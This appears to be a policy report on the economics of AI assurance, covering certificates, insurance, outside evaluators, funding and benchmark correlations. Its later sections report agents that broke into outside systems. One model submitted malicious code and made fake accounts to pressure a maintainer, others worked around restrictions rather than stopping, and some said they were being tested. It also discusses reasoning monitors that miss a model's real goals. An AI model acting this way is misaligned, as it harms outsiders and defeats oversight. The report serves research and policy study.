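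China's government is trying to use insurance to speed up AI adoption. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance. Premiums for technology insurance had already grown by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole industry. This shows insurers can sell more technology insurance with the state's encouragement, but not that anyone adopted AI because of the insurance.

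Exclusions will probably matter most where someone else requires proof of insurance, as the ports did with the tankers. A start-up selling an AI agent to a bank may lose the contract if it can't show that its policy covers the agent's mistakes. Exclusions will probably matter less when the bank's own staff use a chatbot to draft a letter, because nobody asks them for proof of insurance.

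## What do buyers of AI pay to have checked?

Companies that pay for AI certificates mostly want evidence that a product won't leak data, mislead customers or do things nobody authorised. Only two of the 51 requirements in AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, are about severe risks. Taxpayers, donors and AI developers pay for most of the testing for those risks, and a bad result doesn't by itself stop a developer from selling the model.

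### Inside a certificate for AI agents

AIUC, the start-up that insures AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 and updates it every quarter. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities) in July 2026, reproduces the July 15 version. Each requirement lists controls that a company "should" have, and most also list controls that it "may" add.

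| Domain | Requirements | "Should" controls | "May" controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data and privacy** | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| **Security** | 10 | 25 | 17 |
| **Safety** | 12 | 29 | 12 |
| **Reliability** | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| **Accountability** | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| **Society** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | 51 | 118 | 66 |

"Safety" has a rather commercial meaning here, covering chatbot behavior that would embarrass a retailer. The tests in that domain check for distressed or angry responses, risky advice, offensive content, bias and deception. They also check whether an agent discusses subjects it should avoid, such as politics or healthcare.

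AIUC gives the example of an agent that might pay a refund it shouldn't. The company should restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log everything it does with them. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions or open restricted data. As a supplemental control, the company may also require a person to approve sensitive actions.

The requirements that apply to a product depend on what it can do and where the company uses it. AIUC describes at least five as optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring risks over time, letting users intervene in real time, running a quality management system, and documenting how the system works. In March 2026, when there were 49 requirements, the software vendor Aguardic listed all seven data and privacy requirements as mandatory and the nine security requirements as a mix of mandatory and optional.

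Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover deliberate attacks, harmful outputs, off-limits subjects, made-up facts, misuse of tools, and any other high risks the company has identified. AIUC runs these recurring technical tests. Accredited auditors examine the company's policies and controls; BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises this service. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate, and the company is reassessed every year.

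AIUC writes the standard, tests the product, issues the certificate and sells insurance to companies that pass. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, guests from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman argued that the insurance gives the tester a stake in accurate results. This applies only to customers who buy a policy and to the harms it covers. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

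The two requirements about severe risks concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, a company should have test results from the developer of the underlying model, while filtering or monitoring its own users for such misuse is optional. A company whose agent runs on an OpenAI model can therefore hand over OpenAI's test results.

This division of labour is sensible, since a small software company could hardly test a model for biological weapons knowledge. But it means the certificate adds no independent check on those risks. Of the 184 controls, 4 are specifically about severe misuse and none is specifically about people losing control of a model on a large scale, although the limits on tools and unauthorised actions deal with small versions of that problem.

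AIUC argues that testing the underlying model can't show whether a particular deployment is under control. Testing one deployment also can't show what the model could do elsewhere.

Vendors seem to value the certificate mainly because it helps them sell. The podcast guests claimed that AIUC's 100-page audit report replaces about 70% of the back-and-forth over customers' questionnaires. In November 2026, BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A month earlier, the American accountants' institute AICPA had joined AIUC to offer an assurance certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as a review of "business risk", an accurate name for most of what AIUC-1 covers.

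### A certificate for the paperwork

The main alternative is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, not the safety of any individual model, as CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* explains. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and the organisation selects those that apply and records its choices.

According to the certifier DQS, an accredited certifier audits the organisation in two stages, issues the certificate and returns periodically to check that the management system is still in place. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the certified "organisation" could be a single department rather than the whole company.

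Suppose a company's chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong. An ISO auditor would check who is responsible for the error rate, whether the company has assessed the risk and how it handles complaints. If the company did all this properly and decided that the error rate was acceptable, it could probably still get the certificate. An AIUC-1 tester, by contrast, would put questions to the chatbot and count the wrong answers.

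Good management is still useful, and a developer could use such a management system for severe risks as well as ordinary ones. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. A buyer can infer from the certificate that Anthropic has assigned responsibilities and keeps records, but not what its models can do.

### Who examines the models themselves?

Government institutes and non-profit evaluators do most of the outside testing for dangerous capabilities and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). The UK AI Security Institute, for example, ran the tests in which models took unauthorised action on the live internet. It can advise a developer but is not a regulator.

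In 2025 METR, an American non-profit, assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, by copying itself and surviving outside its developer's control, or by sabotaging the developer. METR concluded that all three were unlikely. OpenAI gave METR confidential information for the assessment on the condition that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff approve the report before publication. METR said it had not accepted this condition for any other report on its website.

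| | Who pays | Who sees the result | Does a failure stop a sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIUC-1** | The company selling the agent | The company and the customers it shows the report to | Only if a customer insists on the certificate |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | The organisation seeking the certificate | Customers see the certificate, and the organisation sees the findings | Only if a customer insists on the certificate |
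| **UK AI Security Institute** | Taxpayers | The developer and the government, and the public when the institute publishes | No, unless the developer chooses to hold the model back |
| **METR** | Mostly donors | The developer, and usually the public | No, unless the developer chooses to hold the model back |

METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay for their own evaluations, but it also means that METR needs the developer's cooperation for each one.

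A developer's customers don't appear in this table as buyers of severe-risk testing, which would mostly protect outsiders.

### The audits that AVERI wants

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote much deeper examinations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders with secure access to non-public information verify developers' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover the models a developer sells, the models it uses only internally, how it protects its information, and how it makes decisions about safety.

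The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. Level 1 roughly matches today's practice, with limited testing and restricted access to models, while Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", according to the technology news site The Decoder. Presumably that means strong enough for rival countries to rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. If today's practice roughly meets Level 1, this baseline would mainly bring the less open developers up to the standard of the others.

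AVERI doesn't plan to do the audits itself. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that existing accounting, auditing and testing firms could do the work, or that new companies could. If developers hired these firms the way companies hire accountants, they would be choosing their own auditors, which has caused problems elsewhere. Outsiders could not inspect the confidential evidence, so they would have to rely on the auditor's published conclusions. An unfavorable audit would stop a sale only if customers, insurers or the law required the developer to pass.

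### Where the money goes

The best figures on the size of the market come from Britain. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the government's technology department (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK. They employed about 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy (roughly, their revenue minus what they paid other firms for supplies).

That definition of assurance is very broad. Of the 524 firms, 225 were AI developers, 182 were companies with other lines of business, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and did their assurance in-house. Only 84 specialised in assurance, and they accounted for £360 million of the total. Many of the products were training, advice or software tools, so even the specialists were not all independent inspectors. The department's later *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges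 that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

Forecasts are even less reliable. In November 2024 the department thought the British market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Ten months later it forecast £18.8 billion, assuming the country removed barriers to adopting AI. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist, who was raising money at the time, predicted in Fortune (2025) that the market for AI agent insurance would reach $500 billion by 2030. That is about a hundred times Deloitte's forecast for all AI insurance in 2032.

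There is no good worldwide total for either commercial assurance or work on severe risks. Some of the larger known sums give an idea of the scale:

| Recipient | Amount | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LMArena** | $100 million from investors | May 2025 | Ranks models by users' votes |
| **Irregular** | $80 million from investors | September 2025 | Tests AI security, including for frontier developers |
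| **CalypsoAI** | $180 million purchase price | September 2025 | Tests and protects companies' AI systems |
| **AIUC** | $40 million from investors | By September 2026 | Certifies and insures AI agents |
| **UK taskforce that became the AI Security Institute** | £100 million from government | 2023 | Studies and tests frontier models |
| **AI Safety Fund** | Over $10 million from developers and foundations | October 2023 | Gives grants for safety research |
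| **METR** | $17 million from donors | 2024 | Tests models for severe risks |
| **Technical safety researchers** | About $40 million offered by Open Philanthropy | Early 2025 | Research on making AI safe |
| **The Alignment Project** | £15 million from governments, foundations and companies | July 2025 | Funds research on alignment |
| **AVERI** | $7.5 million from donors | January 2026 | Designs and promotes audits |

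The AIUC figure comes from *AIUC $40m*, by a consultant, Neely (2026), and may include the $15 million that AIUC raised in 2025. AVERI was aiming to raise $13 million, enough for 14 staff for two years. Its donors include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), some employees of AI developers, and AIUC, which could benefit from wider demand for outside checks.

Adding up the two halves of the table would be misleading. Investors expect a return, while donors don't, and neither sum is a year's spending. The categories also overlap. Irregular has commercial investors, but part of its work is testing whether frontier models can carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Amazon both supported the Alignment Project, so the same money could count as government, philanthropic or corporate funding. Britain also has an £11 million fund for new kinds of assurance, according to the OECD's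 *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), and some of that money could go to either kind of work.

The largest missing figure is developers' own spending on severe risks. They employ many of the world's safety researchers and give them expensive computing power, so this spending could well exceed all the grants in the table combined. But developers don't publish comparable budgets, and much of the work has two purposes. For example, a method that stops a model from deceiving its users may make it both safer and a better product.

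With those caveats, commercial buyers and investors seem to put far more money into checking products than governments and donors put into outside testing for severe risks. The British specialists alone added £360 million in a year, several times what METR or AVERI is likely to have spent in any year.

### Do buyers at least reward reliability?

Customers might pay for models that make fewer mistakes even if they aren't paying to prevent catastrophes, but one public measure suggests they don't insist on such models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and measures how often, when a model can't give the correct answer, it guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

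Artificial Analysis (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. The other rates below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026). The last column shows what the differences could mean for a user if every model could correctly answer 60 questions out of 100. In reality, some can answer more than others.

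| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra** | 59% | 24 |
| **Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5** | 50% | 20 |
| **Google's Gemini 4 Carbon** | 11% | 4 |
| **Google's Gemini 4 Argon** | 4% | 2 |

The rate alone can mislead a buyer. Out of 100 questions, a model that knows 90 answers and guesses at 59% of the rest gets about 6 wrong, while a model that knows 60 and guesses at 20% of the rest gets 8 wrong. Still, the gap between 4% and 59% is very large for products that compete directly.

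Developers also don't seem to have to choose between making a model capable and making one that rarely guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's general ranking in October while guessing only 11% of the time. If buyers cared a lot about guessing, OpenAI and Anthropic would be under heavy pressure to catch up, yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year before the October test.

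This is suggestive but far from conclusive. Anthropic earned that revenue before these results came out, probably in part from older models. Many of its customers use its models to write code, which they can check by running. Companies can also let a model look up facts, so its tendency to guess from memory matters less. A proper test would compare sales of similar models at similar prices before and after customers learned their guessing rates, but there doesn't seem to be one.

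Some customers may also be buying reliability that vendors add after the model is built. AIUC-1 calls for companies to check facts or flag uncertain answers, and for quarterly tests of whether the finished agent makes up facts. A vendor could build a fairly reliable agent on a model that guesses a lot, and a buyer who looked only at the agent would have no reason to mind.

### Why companies don't ask for more

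Many companies don't know what they could learn from assurance. DSIT surveyed 1,347 business leaders for its 2024 report. Almost all had heard of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 35% were familiar with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Red teaming is one of the main ways to look for severe risks. Only 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations.

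The department also found that most users of assurance wanted to protect their reputations. This fits what AIUC-1 tests. A rude chatbot can damage the reputation of the shop that uses it, but if a model helped with a biological attack, few people would blame a shop that used the same model for customer service.

Consumers don't put much pressure on companies either. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, participants wanted more information about assurance for high-risk uses of AI. But they often decided whether to trust a technology based on a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark. The department concluded that consumers' purchases don't give businesses a clear signal about which risks matter.

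Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and campaigners, reached similar conclusions in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*. It found that four things hold back demand: unclear regulation, little awareness of what outside assurance offers, limited knowledge of the risks of new systems, and companies' fear of exposing their secrets. That fear can also make assurance worse, because assurers can't properly examine a system they can't see. Other companies then have less reason to pay for it.

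Buyers who would suffer directly from a serious failure are more interested in assurance. In British defence and security, Imperial College London found that demand came partly from the danger of errors with serious consequences and the need to check AI providers' claims. Even there, confusion about what was on offer, a lack of funding and slow procurement held demand back.

Demand for AI assurance may be growing. In June 2026 the trade body techUK wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors were requiring evidence of assurance, insurers were considering it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams were starting to put AI governance into contracts. TechUK represents technology companies and helps to lead the government's work on assurance, so it has reasons to be optimistic. But the spread of AIUC-1 certificates in 2026 also suggests that demand is growing.

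The law will probably influence what these buyers ask for. British companies seeking assurance already look to foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits, according to DSIT. A law that requires bias audits creates demand for them, but little demand for tests of models' weapons knowledge. When Partnership on AI asked people at a workshop which measures would do most to increase demand, the most common answer was legislation, chosen by 46% of the 76 who responded. Promoting insurance was among the less popular answers.

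## Do the safeguards that customers pay for also reduce severe risks?

The safeguards that customers pay for only partly overlap with those that reduce severe risks. Customers will pay for AI models that make fewer mistakes and follow instructions, and for limits on what agents can do. The limits in particular could also prevent severe accidents. Customers have much less reason to pay to stop criminals from misusing a model, or to make a model safe while its developer is still testing it. In 2026 AI agents interfered with outsiders' computer systems several times, and there is little sign that customers asked for the pauses and extra security that followed.

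### A safety method that made a better product

An assistant that lies to its user or ignores instructions is hard to sell. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to work on some of the same problems as people who fear losing control of AI.

Training from human feedback is the best example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write in code. In one experiment, people compared about 900 pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, choosing the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the robot practised until that program scored it highly. The researchers saw the method as a step towards safe AI.

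OpenAI later used human feedback to train language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. It used the same method for ChatGPT, released later that year. Trout notes that developers have refined the method extensively and that it remains central to the leading models.

So safety work can be profitable. But customers started paying for it only after researchers had shown that the method worked, and in 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit with hardly anything to sell.

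Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make a more general case for relying on demand. They argue that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to companies adopting AI, so buyers should value anything that reduces that uncertainty. In their formula, a project's value is its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty is the standard deviation of the return (a measure of how much it could vary) multiplied by the buyer's aversion to risk.

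Suppose a company expects an AI project to earn £1 million, with a standard deviation of £2 million, and has a risk aversion of 0.3. The project is worth £400,000 to the company (£1 million minus 0.3 × £2 million). A safeguard that halved the standard deviation would raise this to £700,000, so the company would pay up to £300,000 for it. But a safeguard that only prevented harm to strangers who would never sue would change neither the expected earnings nor the standard deviation, so the company would pay nothing for it. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it, and they don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

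### Does safety come free with capability?

Customers pay for more capable models, so it would help if those models were also safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They combined scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of capability, then compared it with scores on safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and −1 that they rank in opposite orders.

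| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| **Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations** | 0.82 |
| **Avoiding common misconceptions** | 0.81 |
| **Answering requests the way people prefer** | 0.79 |
| **Not seeking power in text adventure games** | −0.46 |
| **Not just repeating the user's preferred answer** | −0.67 |

The more capable models showed more knowledge of ethics but behaved worse in the last two tests. Those two are probably closer to the severe risks, since a model could correctly identify an action as wrong and still take it. The models are old, though, and a text adventure is very different from a real attack.

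The results for false statements are similar. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy (whether a model's beliefs match the facts) from honesty (whether its statements match its beliefs under pressure to lie). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A customer who pays for fewer factual errors may therefore not get a model that is honest under pressure. Newer models may be better, since Trout and colleagues report sustained gains on published tests of honesty.

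Training a model to follow instructions can both help and harm outsiders. It makes the model easier for its developer to control, but it would also make the model more useful to a criminal. Ren and colleagues mention the objection that developers have reduced alignment to "business alignment", which means satisfying people's preferences about tasks such as writing code and summarising documents.

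Resistance to manipulated inputs is more likely to help everyone, because an agent that obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or email could leak its owner's data or attack someone else. But *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models that resist these attacks don't necessarily refuse harmful work. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest of 18 models on resisting hidden instructions (0.94 out of 1), but only 0.42 on AgentHarm, which asks agents to do harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B came second to last on hidden instructions and first on AgentHarm. It is a small model, and AgentHarm gives a safe score to an agent that tries a harmful task and fails, so it may have scored well because it couldn't do the tasks rather than because it refused them.

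Refusing dangerous requests mostly benefits people other than the customer, and customers find it annoying when a model refuses something harmless. Test results are more consistent for refusals. Models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to refuse forbidden requests in a separate test where users tried to trick them. The correlation was 0.72 after Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' knowledge, but with only 19 models, the true figure could be much lower. Neither test measures harm in the real world.

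Wang and colleagues also tested about 20 models on retail customer service and on whether they avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Models with more knowledge tended to do better at customer service (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.44). A shop that chose its model by how well it served customers would have had no reason to notice the worse results on blackmail and leaks.

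### Are agents at least becoming more reliable?

Business customers most obviously want reliability, which has improved more slowly than capability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time.

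The consistency measure doubles the share of runs in which an agent succeeded at a task, subtracts one and squares the result. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

Over 24 months of large gains in capability, overall reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the research tasks. Agents coped well with broken tools but could still fail because someone reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

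This is a problem for the view that demand will make AI safe, because it suggests that developers have struggled to supply even the safety that customers want for themselves. However, the newest models judged their own chances of success better and broke far fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues think this uneven progress suggests that developers deliberately trained for these improvements. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a customer would want fixed.

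Even a very good result would be weak evidence about rare disasters. Running 26 customer-service tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If an agent did something terrible in one run out of 100, it would have about a 27% chance of finishing all 130 without an incident. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that good average behaviour can't hide rare, serious failures. They also warn that an agent could behave consistently and predict its own failures well while still pursuing goals its user didn't intend.

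### Safeguards that customers rarely see

Limits and logs are probably the clearest case of safeguards that protect both customers and other people. A company that caps the refunds its agent can pay protects its own money. The same kind of limit can stop an agent from reaching a stranger's computer, and a log helps people find out what went wrong. But a customer pays for controls on its own agent, not on the developer's experiments.

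Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. Protecting the weights gives customers little direct benefit, but it benefits the developer a lot because the weights are among its most valuable secrets. However, protection good enough to keep out a competitor might not keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

Developers use new models internally before selling them, so a deceptive model could do damage before any customer sees it. The law gives developers some reason to check for this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is built around Californian and EU rules, covers released models and some internal use in which a model might get around oversight. OpenAI's monitoring is imperfect because it relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training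 for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company trains its models in a way meant to reduce this risk.

Customers reward alignment research that makes small improvements to today's methods, but mostly not research on systems that don't exist yet. Trout reports that many experts doubt small improvements will be enough as models become more capable.

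| Safeguard | Does the customer benefit? | Do outsiders benefit? | Evidence that it reduces severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer false statements** | Yes, a lot | A little | Weak. More accurate models were not more honest |
| **Following instructions** | Yes, a lot | It depends who gives the instructions | Mixed. It helps developers keep control but also helps criminals |
| **Resisting manipulated inputs** | Yes | Yes, if a hijacked agent could attack them | Some, but models that resist may still do harmful tasks |
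| **Limits and logs on agents** | Yes | Yes, if they also cover tests and internal use | Fairly good. In several 2026 incidents limits were missing or failed |
| **Refusing dangerous requests** | Rarely, and mistaken refusals are a nuisance | Yes | Some. Separate tests agree, but neither measures real harm |
| **Protecting model weights** | Not much, though the developer does | Yes | Mostly a matter of logic, since a thief could remove other safeguards |
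| **Testing for deception before internal use** | Not much | Yes | Limited. Harm can occur before release, but tests can miss deception |
| **Alignment research** | Yes, if it improves current products | Yes, especially if it works on future models | Human feedback helps today. Nobody knows how well it will work on much more capable models |

### Why competition helps customers more than outsiders

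Trout reviews the economics of how competition affects how much care companies take. Customers treat safety as part of a product's quality, so a company whose rivals sell something similar can win business by being safer. In some models, it takes more care than is worthwhile. His example is AI's tendency to make up facts, which has discouraged companies from using it for important work. A developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage.

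Outsiders aren't customers, so they can't press a company to be careful by taking their business elsewhere. In theory, the law can protect them instead. In the simplest models, a company that must pay for all the harm it does takes proper care no matter how strong the competition is. But Trout finds that competition can lead companies to take less care to protect outsiders if safety research is expensive upfront and rivals can copy it, or if other research earns more.

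Suppose a $10 million research project would save each of five developers $4 million in future accident costs. Together they would save $20 million, so the project is worth doing. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, while its four rivals copied the results for free. Each would rather wait for another to pay. A patent or trade secret might solve this problem for an ordinary product, but here it would keep a useful safety method from the other four developers.

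Competition between developers makes this worse. A start-up that is losing billions of dollars a year may worry much more about falling behind than about a disaster that will probably never happen. A disaster at one developer could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Every developer therefore has some reason to be careful, but its rivals would suffer most of the damage.

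The evidence for this is thin. One study found that companies in less competitive industries did more to control pollution, but later work contradicted it. For AI, Trout cites reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer said "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. That seems like a lot to conclude from the wording of a survey question. Trout's employer would also gain from the insurance requirement he recommends.

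### How rewarding one kind of safety can reduce another

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bigger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

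Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 weeks to divide between reducing its chatbot's wrong answers and checking whether its next model might attack other companies' computers. The benefit of each task grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so the first few weeks are the most useful. The team values both tasks equally and spends 50 weeks on each. Then customers start choosing chatbots by their accuracy, which doubles the benefit of reducing wrong answers. The team still values checking for attacks as much as it did before, but it now does best by spending 80 weeks on wrong answers and only 20 on checking for attacks, a 60% drop.

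This assumes the team's time is fixed. Extra sales might pay for more staff, but at the new split the team would need 250 weeks to get back to 50 weeks on attacks. The conclusion can also reverse if the two kinds of work help each other. A tool that catches an agent lying to a customer might also catch it planning an attack. Rewarding honesty would then make work on attacks more productive too. Human feedback probably had some of this effect.

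An obvious remedy is to measure and reward the neglected task too, but the available measures are poor. In one test that Wang and colleagues examined, a model classifies records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them about safety. Tests that claimed to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models differently. Scores on BBQ, a well-known bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with scores on other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report for a new commercial model. A buyer who rewarded the best BBQ score might therefore mainly be rewarding good reasoning, although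 disagreement between tests doesn't prove that any of them is bad, since "bias" can mean several things.

### When agents reached outsiders

The break-in at Hugging Face was the best known of several incidents in 2026 that affected outsiders. In June an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The government didn't learn of this until September.

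*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes another case. During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack when the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when the institute asked it separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful.

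This is an example of the gap between knowing what is right and doing it. It doesn't show how the model would behave for an ordinary customer, because the institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

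Anthropic found more cases in its own records (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case, which Fortune also reported that month, a smaller Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam.

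Better instruction-following, which customers do want, might have prevented some of these incidents.

### Who wanted the pauses?

OpenAI announced the first pause on August 18. It had stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold. The main reasons OpenAI gives in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) are the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. The statement doesn't mention pressure from customers or governments. It also doesn't say who inside the company argued for the pause, so staff may have played a part.

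The company also separated risky experiments from the internet more strictly and extended its automatic monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. If the monitoring raises an alarm and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. A spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

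Customers could still have mattered indirectly. Their payments help fund the monitoring, and OpenAI had good reason to fear that another break-in would hurt sales. But that fear is a reason to avoid incidents that become public, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

Australia's government did apply pressure, but not until late September, more than a month after OpenAI had announced its new rules and too late to cause the August pause. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the incident in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

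By then OpenAI had stopped work again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models without live internet access (OpenAI described this in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*). Anthropic responded to its own findings in October by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

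The developers therefore seem to have made most of these decisions themselves, usually after discovering that an agent had already got out. The main exception is Anthropic's latest delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted this. There is no sign that customers asked for the delay, which will probably make them wait longer for the new model.

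## Can assurance raise total harm by spreading a technology?

Assurance can raise total harm if it spreads a technology faster than it makes each use safer. This was probably rare with the older technologies, because assurance seldom caused much of their growth. Everyday harm from AI agents may follow the same pattern. Some of the worst AI risks may not, because they depend much more on how capable the most advanced model is than on how many people use AI.

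### How much growth cancels a safeguard?

Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use. If a safeguard removes 80% of the harm per use, a fifth remains, so total harm returns to its original level once use has grown fivefold. In general, the growth factor that cancels the safeguard's effect is 1 divided by the share of harm that remains. Use has to double if the safeguard removes half the harm per use, and grow a hundredfold if it removes 99%.

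Imagine that 1,000 companies use an AI agent to send payments, and that each company's agent does £100 of harm a year. An outside tester finds the worst faults, the vendor fixes them, and the harm drops to £20 per company. The tester's certificate also attracts new customers. The first 1,000 companies each gain £150 a year from the agent, while later ones, which need it less, gain £50 on average.

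| | Companies | Total harm | Gain to users | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the test** | 1,000 | £100,000 | £150,000 | £50,000 |
| **Use triples** | 3,000 | £60,000 | £250,000 | £190,000 |
| **Use grows eightfold** | 8,000 | £160,000 | £500,000 | £340,000 |

The last row has the most harm and the best overall result, so more harm can be worth accepting. But the final column subtracts one group's losses from another's gains. If the harm falls on outsiders, people who were never consulted are £60,000 worse off than before the test.

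Some of the new uses may also do more harm than good. A company that gains only £5 a year from the agent will still use it if strangers bear the £20 of harm. Economists would say its activity level is too high, even if its care level is fine. In Trout's car example, the activity level is how many miles someone drives, and the care level is how cautiously they drive each mile.

A certificate that reassures buyers without improving the product removes none of the harm, so any growth it causes makes things worse.

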